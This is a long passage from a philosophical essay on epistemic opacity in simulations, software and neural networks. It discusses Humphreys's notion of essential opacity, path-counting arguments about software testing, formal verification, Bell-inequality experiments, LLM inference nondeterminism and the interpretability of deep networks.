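Frigg and Reiss argue that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems, and that the problems specific to them are mostly mathematical or psychological. Their example is a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. If the hinge is locked, the arm swings as an ordinary pendulum, whose equation physicists can solve exactly. If the hinge can move, they have to calculate the motion numerically. Frigg and Reiss then suppose that a mathematician introduces a new class of functions, one of which solves the harder equation. They say this would be an important advance in mathematics but would not change how the model relates to the world, since the symbol for the angle would still stand for the angle.

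Humphreys replies that something would change, because the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. This supports his claim that simulations are philosophically new, but it weakens the case for essential opacity. If the mathematician in the example can make the relation transparent by publishing a function, without altering anybody's brain, then the opacity must have depended on the mathematics available at the time and not only on human nature.

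Mathematicians have made advances of this kind before. Sines and cosines describe an ordinary pendulum well only when its swings are small. The exact solution for large swings uses elliptic functions, which Abel and Jacobi developed in the 1820s.

The best defence of Humphreys is that he says the opacity would disappear from the relation between the model and the application, not that anyone could then follow the simulation. The new function would give scientists a second way to get from the equation to the answer, but the old computation would have as many steps as before. On this reading, the computation can remain essentially opaque. However, its opacity would then matter much less, since a scientist with the exact solution could ignore the computation.

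Humphreys adds that simulations are unavoidable "during our era", which is enough to make them philosophically interesting even if better mathematics replaces them one day. He also thinks that some simulations have no such replacement. In agent-based models, such as Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation, many simulated individuals follow simple rules, and large patterns emerge that nobody wrote into the program. Humphreys says that people can discover some of these patterns only by running the simulation. This claim is stronger than the one about human speed and would need a separate argument, because it concerns the process as much as the people studying it.

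Frigg and Reiss concede that simulations create one practical difficulty. When a model with an exact solution disagrees with the data, scientists know that one of its assumptions is wrong, unless they have made a simple slip. With a simulation, the fault may instead lie in the calculation. Agreement with the data is also harder to interpret, because two errors may have cancelled out.

### What belongs to a knower's nature

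Boge and Grünke try to make the definition of essential opacity precise. They write it roughly as follows, where p is the process and i is a piece of information about it:

Oₑ(p, X) ↔ ∀t ∃i [N(X, t) = n → (¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t))]

In words, p is essentially opaque to X if, whenever X has nature n, there is some relevant piece of information about p that X does not know. N stands for X's nature at a time, K for knowing and R for relevance.

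The formula replaces "cannot know" with "never knows" because Boge and Grünke want to avoid strong assumptions about what is possible. But this makes it too broad, since it also covers someone who could read a ten-page manual but never does, and whose ignorance is clearly pragmatic. To separate the two kinds of opacity, the definition has to say what X could know, which brings back the question of what X's nature allows.

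Boge and Grünke treat a knower's nature as something that can change, since technology might one day give people better minds. They consider defining the nature of a knower X as every state that X could possibly reach, but reject this as close to trivial. That definition would amount to saying that X cannot know something because X cannot know it. A very narrow definition is not much use either. If human nature means an unaided brain, then nearly everyone is by nature unable to multiply two 50-digit numbers, which anyone can do with a pencil and paper.

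A useful definition therefore has to allow the knower some help, but it is hard to say how much. Scientists already rely on instruments and colleagues, and they can now ask an AI system to read code. Suppose an AI assistant reads all 100 million lines of the ATLAS code and reports, correctly, that they contain no errors. If the person and the assistant together count as the knower, the code may no longer be opaque.

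Humphreys could answer that the person now knows that every line is correct but still doesn't know what the lines say. Whatever tools people use, a human mind can absorb and remember only so much of the results. The assistant could write a summary, but a summary leaves things out. If the missing details are relevant, the process is still opaque to the reader. If they aren't, the process was less opaque than it seemed, because the reader never needed to know them.

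I think this is the strongest version of the view, though it depends heavily on which elements are relevant. It also explains why AI assistants do not remove the anthropocentric predicament, because the person who relies on one has to evaluate another machine whose abilities exceed their own, much as Schliesser's ruler has to watch the inspectors. But the view doesn't show that people need to know what the steps are. For many purposes, it would be enough to know that they are correct.

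### Representations without human concepts

*Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (2017), by Rafael Alvarado (not Ramón Alvarado) and Humphreys, describes another limit, which having more time would not help with. Representational opacity concerns what the parts of a computational model stand for. In the equation for a pendulum, one symbol stands for the length and another for the angle, so a physicist can see what a longer pendulum would do by changing one number. The parts of a neural network are not given meanings in this way.

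Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* how Humphreys later applied the idea to neural networks. Humphreys called their representations implicit, because people have to infer what they refer to. He also called them distributed, because many neurons may help represent one feature and each neuron helps represent several. In a passage Ratti quotes, Alvarado and Humphreys observe that some representations match no familiar concept, and ask whether some of them are "permanently unknowable".

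If a network's categories match no human concept, a person could redo every multiplication and still not know what the network had detected. This could happen even in a network small enough to calculate by hand. Representational opacity is therefore more likely than the slowness of human calculation to be a limit that money cannot remove.

It is harder to say whether the limit is permanent. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a "mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise properties such as turbulence, entropy or temperature in it. Physicists can look for entropy because they already have the concept, but they had to invent it in the nineteenth century. As with the double pendulum, an obstacle that seems to come from human nature, such as a missing concept,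 may be a gap in what people have worked out so far.

*The Industrialization of Research (2026)* raises a similar worry about scientific theories that AI systems might produce. It compares them with chess engines, which play better than any human but whose calculations do not correspond to the concepts human players use. Such a theory might predict experiments extremely well but leave scientists unable to argue about it, extend it or tell when it would fail. The comparison also offers some reason for hope, since strong chess players have learned new ideas by studying engines' games.

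### Human control of science that uses machine learning

Ratti accepts that neural networks can be essentially opaque but thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic about the consequences. Ratti focuses on epistemic control, an idea adapted from debates about who is responsible for autonomous weapons. Scientists have epistemic control to the extent that they can establish that a system meets the standards of their field (tracking) and at least one of them can explain, in the field's terms, how the system produced its result (tracing). A network that diagnoses cancer from non-medical information accidentally left in the image fails the tracking condition, even if its diagnoses are usually right.

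How much opacity matters depends on what scientists want to do. In Ratti's example from cancer genomics, biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops would have to match the parts of a model to genes and biological processes, then work out how these interact. Ratti considers this impossible for the large models that predict best. But biologists also use such models to sort tumours into types, which doesn't require knowing what the parts mean. They can compare the resulting groups with clinical and laboratory measurements.

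Ratti also points out that people make many of the decisions that shape a network. They choose the data, decide what counts as a representative sample, and balance false alarms against missed tumours according to how bad they think each error would be. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation (2026)* draws a related distinction between applying a generic network to any data and using scientific theory to constrain the network's design. For instance, chemists might design a network so that rotating a molecule cannot change the predicted energy.

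This is a good reply to the claim that machines push humans out of the centre of science, but it does little to reduce the opacity. Gichoya and colleagues chose the data, the networks and the tests in their X-ray study, but still could not isolate the features that revealed a patient's race. Comparing a network's results with other measurements works only when those measurements exist. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) similarly accept opaque machine learning in astronomy only where other methods provide independent checks.

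They are more worried about the simulations of hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They call these simulations opaque too, but attribute this to the limits of scientists' current understanding of the models. Better physics might therefore reduce the opacity without any change in human nature.

Ratti does not claim that scientists keep full control. Machine learning serves some goals better than others, and it can push a field towards the ones it serves well. Molecular biologists have traditionally looked for mechanisms, but the tools now encourage them to settle for prediction and classification. If that continues, fewer biologists may try to explain what their models have found, as much because of what their field rewards as because of what they can understand.

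## The view that opacity lies in the process itself

Humphreys's account leaves open whether a better mind could follow what people cannot. Alvarado argues that in some cases a better mind would make no difference. The usual explanations attribute opacity to something about the knower, such as a lack of technical skill, a failure to follow best practice or the limits of human nature. Alvarado argues that these explanations fail for some simulations and machine learning processes, and describes their opacity as agent-neutral, meaning that it does not arise from the knower's limits, and agent-independent, meaning that it does not change with them.

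Opacity can arguably be agent-neutral without being agent-independent. The length of a ten-billion-line program is a fact about the program, not about anyone's mind, but a fast enough reader could still get to the end. Now suppose a short program takes one number from a source of physical noise, uses it and leaves no trace of it. Even a better reader could not recover the number. The opacity in this second case is arguably agent-neutral too, but only here is it also agent-independent, and ontological in the sense that no amount of time or computing power would remove it.

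### Counting the paths through a program

The best-known argument that software is opaque because of its own structure starts from conditional statements, which make a computer do one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. Each such choice can double the number of paths a run of the program might take. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, estimate that ordinary software has about one such choice every ten lines. A program of 1,000 lines, which is very short for scientific software, therefore has about 100 choices and 2^100 paths, or roughly 10^30.

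Symons and Horner argue that the only general way to find out how errors are distributed in a program is to test every path. They calculate that this would take about 10^13 lifetimes of the universe at one test a second. Even a computer that ran a billion tests a second would need about 4 × 10^13 years, some 2,900 times the present age of the universe.

Faster computers barely help. Symons and Horner put the practical limit at about 10^8 paths, which a program reaches at roughly 270 lines (they round this up to 300). A computer a billion times faster could handle a billion times as many paths, but 30 more choices in the program would multiply the number of paths by about that much, so the limit would rise only from about 270 lines to about 570.

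These errors occur in practice. Symons and Horner cite a 1997 study by Les Hatton of about 15 scientific programs, each at least 50,000 lines long, whose results were reliable to at most one significant digit. They add that a controller with this precision, set to keep a nuclear reactor's coolant at 500 degrees Fahrenheit, could be off by 100 degrees in either direction.

Symons and Alvarado (2016), in *Can we trust Big Data?*, use the path count to support Humphreys's claim that computational methods are opaque. They also consider Newman's remedy of dividing a program into components that people can check separately. Ten components with ten choices each have only 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 paths in total, which are easy to test. Symons and Alvarado reply that the components interact, creating new paths that nobody has tested. Separate tests are enough only if the programmers can guarantee that no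 component disturbs another, and more testing cannot establish this.

The path count is a poor proof of opacity because it counts all the runs a program could make, while Humphreys was concerned with the computation that produces a particular result. Each run takes only one path. Tracing how a 1,000-line program without loops reached a given answer would mean following at most 1,000 lines and 100 choices, which might take an afternoon.

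Symons and Horner also argue that testers cannot rely on random samples because programming errors may not be randomly distributed. This seems too strong, because if a tester picks cases at random from those that will arise in use, the sample is random however the errors are distributed. Such tests can show that failures are uncommon, but they cannot rule out a rare failure, which is a serious limitation if that failure would kill someone.

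Programmers can also choose to write software with fewer paths. As Symons and Horner point out, the software in a typical pacemaker has very few by design, because a fault on an untested path could be fatal. Experimental pacemakers that doctors can control over the internet have far more. So the number of paths may be a feature of the software, but it depends partly on what the manufacturer decided to pay for.

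### Proofs that cover every path

People can prove things about all of a program's paths without running any of them, and this is the most direct reply to the path count. Suppose a program makes 100 two-way choices, and each choice adds either 1 or 2 to a counter that starts at zero. The program has 2^100 paths, but the counter cannot exceed 200 on any path, because it increases 100 times by at most 2.

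Formal verification applies the same idea to real software. Engineers specify exactly what a program must do or never do, then write a mathematical proof that it complies, and a program called a proof checker checks every step. The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of code and that its proof runs to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. With one two-way choice every ten lines, seL4 would have about 10^262 paths. The proof was laborious, at about half a working day per line of code, but checking that many paths one by one would take far longer than the lifetime of the universe.

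Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects language models to make verification much cheaper, partly because their mistakes would do little harm. If a model produces a nonsensical proof, the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

Symons and Horner anticipated part of this reply. In 2014 they objected that model checking, an automated method of testing whether a model of a system meets stated requirements, works only if the software matches a well-behaved model, and that showing this generally takes about as long as testing every path. In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019), they acknowledge that model checking has produced impressive practical results, but argue that no method can completely verify all software that does arithmetic. They add that probably no practising scientist in the field is trying to find such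 a method. An engineer needs a proof about one program, and can often rewrite the program to make the proof easier.

A proof of this kind establishes only what the engineers thought to specify. Symons and Horner observe that both a saw and a stick of dynamite would meet a requirement to cut a piece of wood. The proof also concerns the program as a mathematical object, which Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, distinguishes from the code that creates signals in an actual machine. Hähnle uses this distinction to answer a well-known claim that verification is impossible. The claim confuses the two, since a proof can be valid even if the chip running the code overheats.

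Someone who has proved that the counter never exceeds 200 still doesn't know what it will read after a given run. So verification doesn't give the knowledge of every step that Humphreys's definition requires. But people can know about the errors that a proof covers, even in large programs, and the path count was supposed to show that they couldn't.

Symons and Horner may not need the stronger claim that opacity is independent of all knowers. The title of another of their papers, *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (Symons and Horner, 2016), presents the problem as one for finite agents. Finite agents include far more than human beings, but a large enough one could test all 10^30 paths.

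### Three kinds of opacity in symbols

Boge and Grünke provide a way to state what would be left if the knower could be as large as anyone liked. They start with Humphreys's ordinary definition. In the same notation as before, with N for the knower's nature, K for knowing and R for relevance, ordinary opacity is

O(p, X, t) ↔ ∃i [N(X, t) = n ∧ ¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t)].

In words, X lacks some relevant information about p at t. The knower's nature makes no real difference in this formula, and Boge and Grünke include it only because they need it for the next two.

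The formula for essential opacity, given earlier, drops the particular time, so that X is missing something relevant whenever X has nature n. Fundamental opacity drops the particular knower as well:

O_f(p) ↔ ∀X ∀t ∃i [N(X, t) = n → (¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t))].

Whoever the knower is, and whatever their nature, they are always missing something relevant.

Because "there is some i" comes after "for every X" in the formula, the missing information can be different for different knowers. For example, a drink might have two secret ingredients, each known to a different employee who never tells anyone. Each of these employees is always missing one ingredient and everyone else is missing both, so the recipe satisfies the formula for fundamental opacity. But the two employees already have all the information between them, and they could easily end the opacity by telling each other what they know.

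To exclude this case, the formula has to begin with the missing fact:

∃i ∀X ∀t [N(X, t) = n → (¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t))].

This requires a single relevant fact that nobody ever knows. It is closer to what Alvarado needs, because someone who knows a fact can usually pass it on to someone who doesn't.

Even the stronger formula is too easy to satisfy if X includes only actual people. A program deleted before anyone read it would then be fundamentally opaque, although anyone could have read it. X therefore has to include possible knowers as well, and Boge and Grünke use a famous imaginary one, Laplace's demon.

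### Laplace's demon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence, now called Laplace's demon, that could work out the whole past and future of the universe. Boge and Grünke need only a more modest version, which knows an algorithm's starting conditions, calculates vastly faster than any human and can give a detailed account of errors in the hardware and software. They regard this demon as an extension of human abilities, so any process it can follow is opaque to people only because of their present condition. They call such opacity contingent.

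On this test, simulations are contingently opaque. Many equations in modern physics have no exact solution, but a simulation runs on an approximation that scientists have already turned into computer code. Every rule is written down, so the demon could work through them all.

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, adds another source of opacity. Scientists adjust a simulation themselves, but a training program adjusts a network's weights without their involvement, perhaps over tens of thousands of passes through the data. Scientists cannot tell from the finished weights which steps led to them. Boge and Grünke describe this opacity as induced by the method, to distinguish it from the opacity that simulations have because of their complexity. But they conclude that it is contingent too, because a demon with the data and the initial weights could repeat the whole training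 run.

They also count paths to show how complex these networks are. A network that physicists used to search for new particles had five hidden layers of 300 neurons each, which gives about 10^12 paths from the first of these layers to the last. This number is again far larger than the number of steps needed to process an input. The connections between those layers have only 4 × 300 × 300 = 360,000 weights, and the network does one multiplication for each. A cheap computer can do this in well under a second.

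The demon separates obstacles that more calculation would remove from obstacles that it wouldn't, a distinction the ontological view needs. Humphreys would object to the demon for the same reason he objected to other idealised calculators, but the demon is not supposed to show what scientists can do. Boge and Grünke add that the demon might carry out an algorithm without immediately understanding it, though they think knowing every step would give it an excellent start.

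### Velocities that no experiment can measure

Boge and Grünke's candidate for fundamental opacity comes from quantum mechanics, the theory of very small things such as electrons. The theory describes a particle with a wave function, a mathematical object that gives the probabilities of different measurement results. Most textbooks teach that the particle has no definite position until somebody measures it. In Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, the particle always has a definite position and velocity, and the wave function guides its motion.

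According to Bohmian mechanics, these velocities exist, but no conceivable experiment can measure them. Physicists can write down rival versions of the theory in which the particles move at different velocities and every observable result is the same, so no observation could show which version is right. Someone who trusted Bohm's version and knew the wave function could measure a particle's position and calculate the velocity it must have had, but nobody could check the answer.

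The example also shows that the demon can be understood in two ways. Laplace's original demon knows the position and velocity of every particle by definition, but a demon that had to learn about particles by interacting with them would not know their velocities. Fundamental opacity is possible only if every knower has to get its information by physical means. This condition is reasonable, but the formula doesn't state it.

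### The Bell inequality

A stronger argument would not depend on accepting Bohm's theory. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that experiments could test a class of theories about what particles are like before anyone measures them. Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt published the version below in 1969.

A source prepares pairs of particles and two distant laboratories measure one particle each. The first laboratory chooses at random between two measurements, A and A′, and the second between B and B′. Every measurement gives either +1 or −1. Suppose that each particle carries fixed answers to both measurements, and that a choice made in one laboratory cannot affect the result in the other. Then for each pair, consider the quantity

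A × (B + B′) + A′ × (B − B′).

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. So the quantity is always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs, usually written S, must lie between −2 and 2.

Nobody can make all four measurements on one pair. But if the laboratories choose their measurements independently of the answers the particles carry, the physicists can estimate each part of S from different pairs. Quantum mechanics predicts that, with the right choice of measurements, three of the four averages will be about 0.71 and the fourth about −0.71. S subtracts the fourth average, so it comes to 2√2, or about 2.83, which is the most that quantum mechanics allows.

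Early experiments found values above 2 but left loopholes. For example, a signal might have had time to pass between the laboratories, or the detectors might have missed an unrepresentative group of particles. In 2015 Hensen and colleagues at Delft closed both loopholes in one experiment. They used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart, finished each pair of measurements before light could have crossed the gap, and counted a result from every trial. Over 245 trials they found S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. If the bound of 2 held, the chance of a result at least this extreme would have been at most about 4%.

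That leaves some room for luck, but later experiments do not. In 2023 Storz and colleagues ran a similar test with superconducting circuits 30 metres apart and found S = 2.0747, with an error of 0.0033, over more than a million trials. The excess over 2 was smaller than at Delft, but the chance of getting it by luck was below 10^−108.

This is a good case for ontological opacity because it rests on a proof and a measurement rather than a failed search for hidden answers. The physicists proved that any hidden answers of a certain kind would keep S at or below 2, and then measured a larger value. A bigger laboratory or a faster computer could not find such answers, because they don't exist.

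### What determinists can still say

The result doesn't prove that nature is random, because the proof depends on assumptions that a determinist can reject. One is that a choice in one laboratory cannot affect the result in the other. Bohmian mechanics does without this assumption by allowing instant influence across any distance. It is fully deterministic and predicts the same 2.83. Other determinists suggest that the choices of measurement are not independent of the particles, because both have causes in a shared past. In 2018 physicists tested this by using light from distant quasars to select the measurements. Any shared cause would have had to act at least 7.8 billion years ago, which makes the suggestion less attractive but doesn't refute it. A third option is the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result happens in some branch of the universe.

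But determinism would not make the results predictable. In Bohmian mechanics, a particle's exact starting position determines which result the experimenter gets, but the theory implies that nobody can know that position in advance more precisely than the quantum probabilities allow. After the measurement, a physicist who accepted the theory could work out where the particle must have started. Schliesser's definition requires the steps to be known in time to be of use, and this explanation would always come too late for anyone who had to bet on the result.

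The formulas for opacity require a relevant fact that the knower lacks. If nature really is random, quantum measurements fit these formulas less well than one might expect, because nothing made the result +1 instead of −1, and so there is no such fact. Someone who knows the wave function and the choice of measurement already knows everything there is to know about how the result came about. The question "why +1?" would have no answer, and no amount of resources could provide one. The opacity would therefore be ontological in the everyday sense, but not fundamental opacity as Boge and Grünke define it, because their definition better suits a world with hidden facts.

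### Language models that give different answers

Neural networks can also seem random. A language model produces text one token at a time by calculating a probability for each possible next token. Companies usually have the computer pick randomly among the likely tokens, which makes the answers more varied. At a setting called temperature zero, the computer always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer each time, but in practice the answers often differ.

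Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how the company's researchers traced the cause of the nondeterminism. They sent Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

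Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Many engineers believed that the order varied because the chips that run language models do thousands of calculations in parallel and add each result as it finishes. This would make the variation seem built into the hardware.

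The researchers showed that this was not the main cause. When they repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical down to the last bit. The order of additions depended instead on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. A busy server uses larger batches, so a user's answer could change depending on how many other people were using the server.

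The team then rewrote the relevant routines so that the order stayed the same for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. To measure the slowdown, they ran a smaller model on one chip and requested 1,000 short texts. The standard software took 26 seconds. The first version of the new software took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software.

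The variation was therefore pragmatically opaque. It looked random to users because they could not see the other requests, but the server's operator could in principle have recorded the batches and reproduced any answer. Companies tolerated the variation because they valued fast answers more than identical ones. The fix made answers repeatable but did not explain why the model wrote what it did about Feynman, so a process can be perfectly repeatable and still be opaque.

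Deliberate randomness is usually no different. The computer takes its random choices from a generator like the one behind the elliptic-curve seeds, and anyone who has the starting number can repeat them. If a company used a quantum device instead, nobody could predict which token the computer would pick, but an engineer with a record of the device's outputs could replay the rest of the computation. Only the choice among tokens would lack an explanation. The network would already have calculated the tokens' probabilities, and people who worry about neural networks mostly want to know where those probabilities come from.

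### Discoveries without a theory

Boge and Grünke suspect that machine learning may involve another kind of fundamental opacity, which they call model-opacity. A network might learn to detect a pattern in nature that no existing theory explains. Scientists could then know every step of the network's calculation without knowing which feature of nature made it work.

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) trained networks to recognise signs of a hypothetical new particle in simulated collisions. To find out what information a network was using, the team removed one kind from the data and measured how much worse the network did. In one version, removing information about mass reduced the network's score to about 0.5, no better than guessing. In another, the score stayed above 0.6 until the team also removed information about the angles at which particles flew out. The method worked well, but the team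 had put the new particle into the simulation themselves, so they knew which information to try removing.

Nobody would have such a list for real data from a future collider. Boge and Grünke see no algorithm that leads from a network's output to the right physical theory, so faster calculation might not help even Laplace's demon.

It is doubtful whether this puts the opacity in the network. The demon could follow all the network's steps but would lack a theory of the particles. Boge and Grünke themselves say that the problem is older than machine learning. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, but could not explain why it worked. Niels Bohr published the first explanation in 1913, using ideas about atoms that had not existed in Balmer's day. Physicists had needed new concepts more than faster arithmetic. Boge and Grünke allow that a creature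 able to think of every possible theory would make model-opacity contingent as well, but they see no systematic method it could use.

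## The view that opacity has degrees and levels

Cost, human limits and the nature of the process each explain some cases of opacity, and several philosophers think it is a mistake to choose only one of them. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) starts from the ordinary meaning of the word, by which something is opaque if it is hard to know or understand, for whatever reason. Beisbart calls this a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A simulation can therefore be opaque before anyone has tried to understand it, just as glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

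Beisbart's account excludes some cases that Humphreys's definition includes, such as a short manual that someone could easily read but never does. Beisbart also rejects defining opacity as the impossibility of knowing, because then nobody could overcome it.

A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. For a simulation, the scientists in question have built the program and just run it for the first time. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer can set a threshold to suit the context, as people do with the word "tall".

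### Susan checks every step

Susan is an imaginary super-scientist who knows every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation and has checked that they are correct. Beisbart argues that she may still not understand the simulation.

Susan may not see how the steps are connected. Suppose a variable v is above 1 at some step because, one step earlier, v was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. Susan knows all these values, but she may not realise that the earlier ones are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone differently, because she knows only about the run that took place. Similarly, a chess arbiter who has confirmed that every move in a game was legal may not know why White won, or whether a different twentieth move would have saved Black.

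Humphreys could reply that the connections are relevant elements too, so Susan doesn't know all the elements. But he writes as if the elements of a simulation are its computations, and Beisbart thinks this causes another problem. If the elements are large, such as the whole state of the model at a given time, there are few enough for scientists to know them all. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that all of them are relevant.

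### Why the sea rises 0.44 metres

HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, once predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart distinguishes three levels on which someone could explain why the model gave this figure.

A physical explanation derives the final state of the computer's circuits from their starting state and the laws of electricity, and somebody then has to translate that final state into metres of sea level. A computational explanation goes through the calculations the algorithm required. A representational explanation derives the rise in sea level using only the starting state of the modelled ocean and atmosphere and the equations that govern them.

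The physical and computational explanations are far too long for anyone to know, but the representational one is manageable. Scientists know the starting state and the equations, and they can test the program on problems with known solutions to check that it solves the equations well enough. So it isn't very hard to know why the model gave 0.44 metres.

Understanding why is much harder. Beisbart follows the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that people who understand something can draw conclusions about similar cases. Here, they would have to work out what the rise would have been if the model had treated clouds differently, or which change would have produced 0.32 metres instead. Nobody can do this unaided on any of the three levels.

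Scientists can change the treatment of clouds and run the program again, but that takes time. Beisbart cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month. At that rate, the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days on one processor. Scientists who run a model many times develop a feel for it, but Beisbart points out that this mostly lets them predict whether a quantity will go up or down, not by how much.

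The choice of level also affects what people should try to make transparent. In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips built a model of the British economy from tanks, pipes and valves, in which water stood for money. Someone who adjusted the valve for taxes could watch the flow change elsewhere. A computer program can solve the same equations, but a person reading the code has to find out separately which parts correspond to anything in the economy. A Monte Carlo routine, for example, looks much the same whether the program models a bomb or a stock market. Making the code easier to read may therefore do little to help people understand what it models.

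### A pendulum that becomes transparent

In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees even on Humphreys's own definitions. The same process can be more opaque to a beginner than to an expert, and scientists can sometimes replace a process with a less opaque one. Essential opacity sets a minimum that a given kind of knower cannot get below.

San Pedro's example is an ordinary pendulum. If L is its length, g the strength of gravity and θ the angle of the arm, the equation of motion is

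d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

San Pedro has a computer solve this numerically. But when the angle is small, sin θ is almost equal to θ (the sine of 0.1 is 0.0998). Putting θ in place of sin θ gives an equation that students can solve exactly:

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ₀ is the angle from which somebody releases the pendulum.

The formula makes it easy to answer the sort of question that Susan can't. A full swing takes 2π√(L/g) seconds, which is about two seconds for a one-metre pendulum. Quadrupling the length would double the time, and a heavier weight would make no difference. Someone with only the numerical solution would have to run it again for each new length.

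This sacrifices some accuracy. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, a real swing takes about 0.2% longer than the formula predicts, which hardly matters. At 90 degrees it takes 18% longer.

San Pedro considers the objection that expert knowledge of this kind only moves the opacity from the computation to the expert's judgement. The objection matters little for the pendulum, because anyone with a calculator can check the approximation. It is more serious when experts choose approximations based on long experience and cannot fully explain their choice.

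### Creel's three transparencies

San Pedro leaves open how to measure degrees of opacity. One difficulty is that people can know a lot about a program in one respect and little in another. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used.

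Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Climate modellers often add patches that make a program work but have no scientific motivation, so the program may no longer follow the algorithm they would describe. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which calculation they wanted, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the results of two standard software packages. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a balloon-borne telescope even if the algorithm and the code are correct.

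Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model with published weights, has these transparencies to very different extents. Run transparency is mostly available to anyone with enough hardware to host the model. They can record the prompt, the random numbers and every intermediate result, and with suitable software they can make the answers repeatable, as the Thinking Machines team did with a Qwen model. A customer of an online service can do none of this. Creel also counts knowledge of the training data as run transparency, and the weights don't include a list of that data. People can sometimes infer a little about the data from the model. When Google researchers generated pictures of what an image network had learned to recognize as a dumbbell, the pictures included arms, probably because few or none of the training images showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

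Structural transparency is only partly available for Kimi. Engineers can read the code that runs it and draw a diagram of its layers, but Creel also requires them to understand how the code brings about the result. A diagram doesn't help much with that when the parts are as small, simple and numerous as neurons.

Functional transparency is the rarest of the three. Engineers can state the rules for multiplying weights and choosing tokens, but nobody can state the general rules the trained network follows when it answers questions about, say, history. Creel thinks partial explanations still help. A tool called LIME varies the input to a network around one case and fits a much simpler model to the resulting outputs. For a patient whom the network has diagnosed with flu, LIME might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the main factors. A doctor can use this list, and Creel accepts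 it as a form of functional transparency for that one diagnosis, although the network never used such a list.

### Opacity in use and in training

Other philosophers distinguish kinds of opacity within deep learning. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights resulted from the training data. Doctors can justify a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

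Søgaard looks for the source of each kind of opacity by taking an easily understood model, such as a small decision tree (a short series of if-then questions), and adding one feature of neural networks at a time. Most of the features commonly blamed for opacity turn out not to cause it. For example, a rule that applies to people over 15 years old and six feet tall is easy to follow, even though age and height vary continuously. Size alone can make a model inference-opaque, since nobody can keep track of millions of nested questions. Training on small batches of data, in an order that affects the result, is enough to make a model training-opaque. Even a network with only two weights would be training-opaque if nobody had recorded the order.

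More effort can reduce inference-opacity, but only up to a point. Researchers can look for a smaller model that gives nearly the same answers, but the more they shrink it, the less faithful to the original it tends to be. Some methods remove 19 out of every 20 weights with little loss of performance. If they worked as well on Kimi's roughly three trillion weights, they would leave about 150 billion, which is still far too many for anyone to understand.

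Training-opacity can start out pragmatic and become ontological if the records of training are lost. A company that saves the starting weights and the order of the data can repeat the training later, though someone would still have to make sense of an enormous number of small adjustments. If the company deletes these records, for example to save disk space, the history may be unrecoverable, because different histories can in principle lead to the same weights.

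Søgaard's conclusion about size is probably too simple. A multiplication table with a million entries is large, but one short rule covers all of them. A large network may be hard to understand because nobody has found a short description of what it does.

Søgaard compares these two kinds of opacity with a similar pair from Boge, who separates the question of how a network changes in response to data from the question of what it has learned. Researchers can make progress on either question without the other. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied how networks learn by training small ones on artificial patterns, whose content hardly mattered, and tracking how much information each layer carried. The layers first gained information about the right answer and then lost information about the input, though later researchers found that the second phase depends on the type of neuron. Chang, Cohen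 and Ostdiek did not study the training process in their particle experiment, but they found that their networks relied on mass and angles.

Effort reduces how-opacity fairly reliably, because researchers can record a training run and repeat it under different conditions. It reduces what-opacity less reliably, because researchers don't know what to test for if a network has picked up on something that nobody has a concept for.

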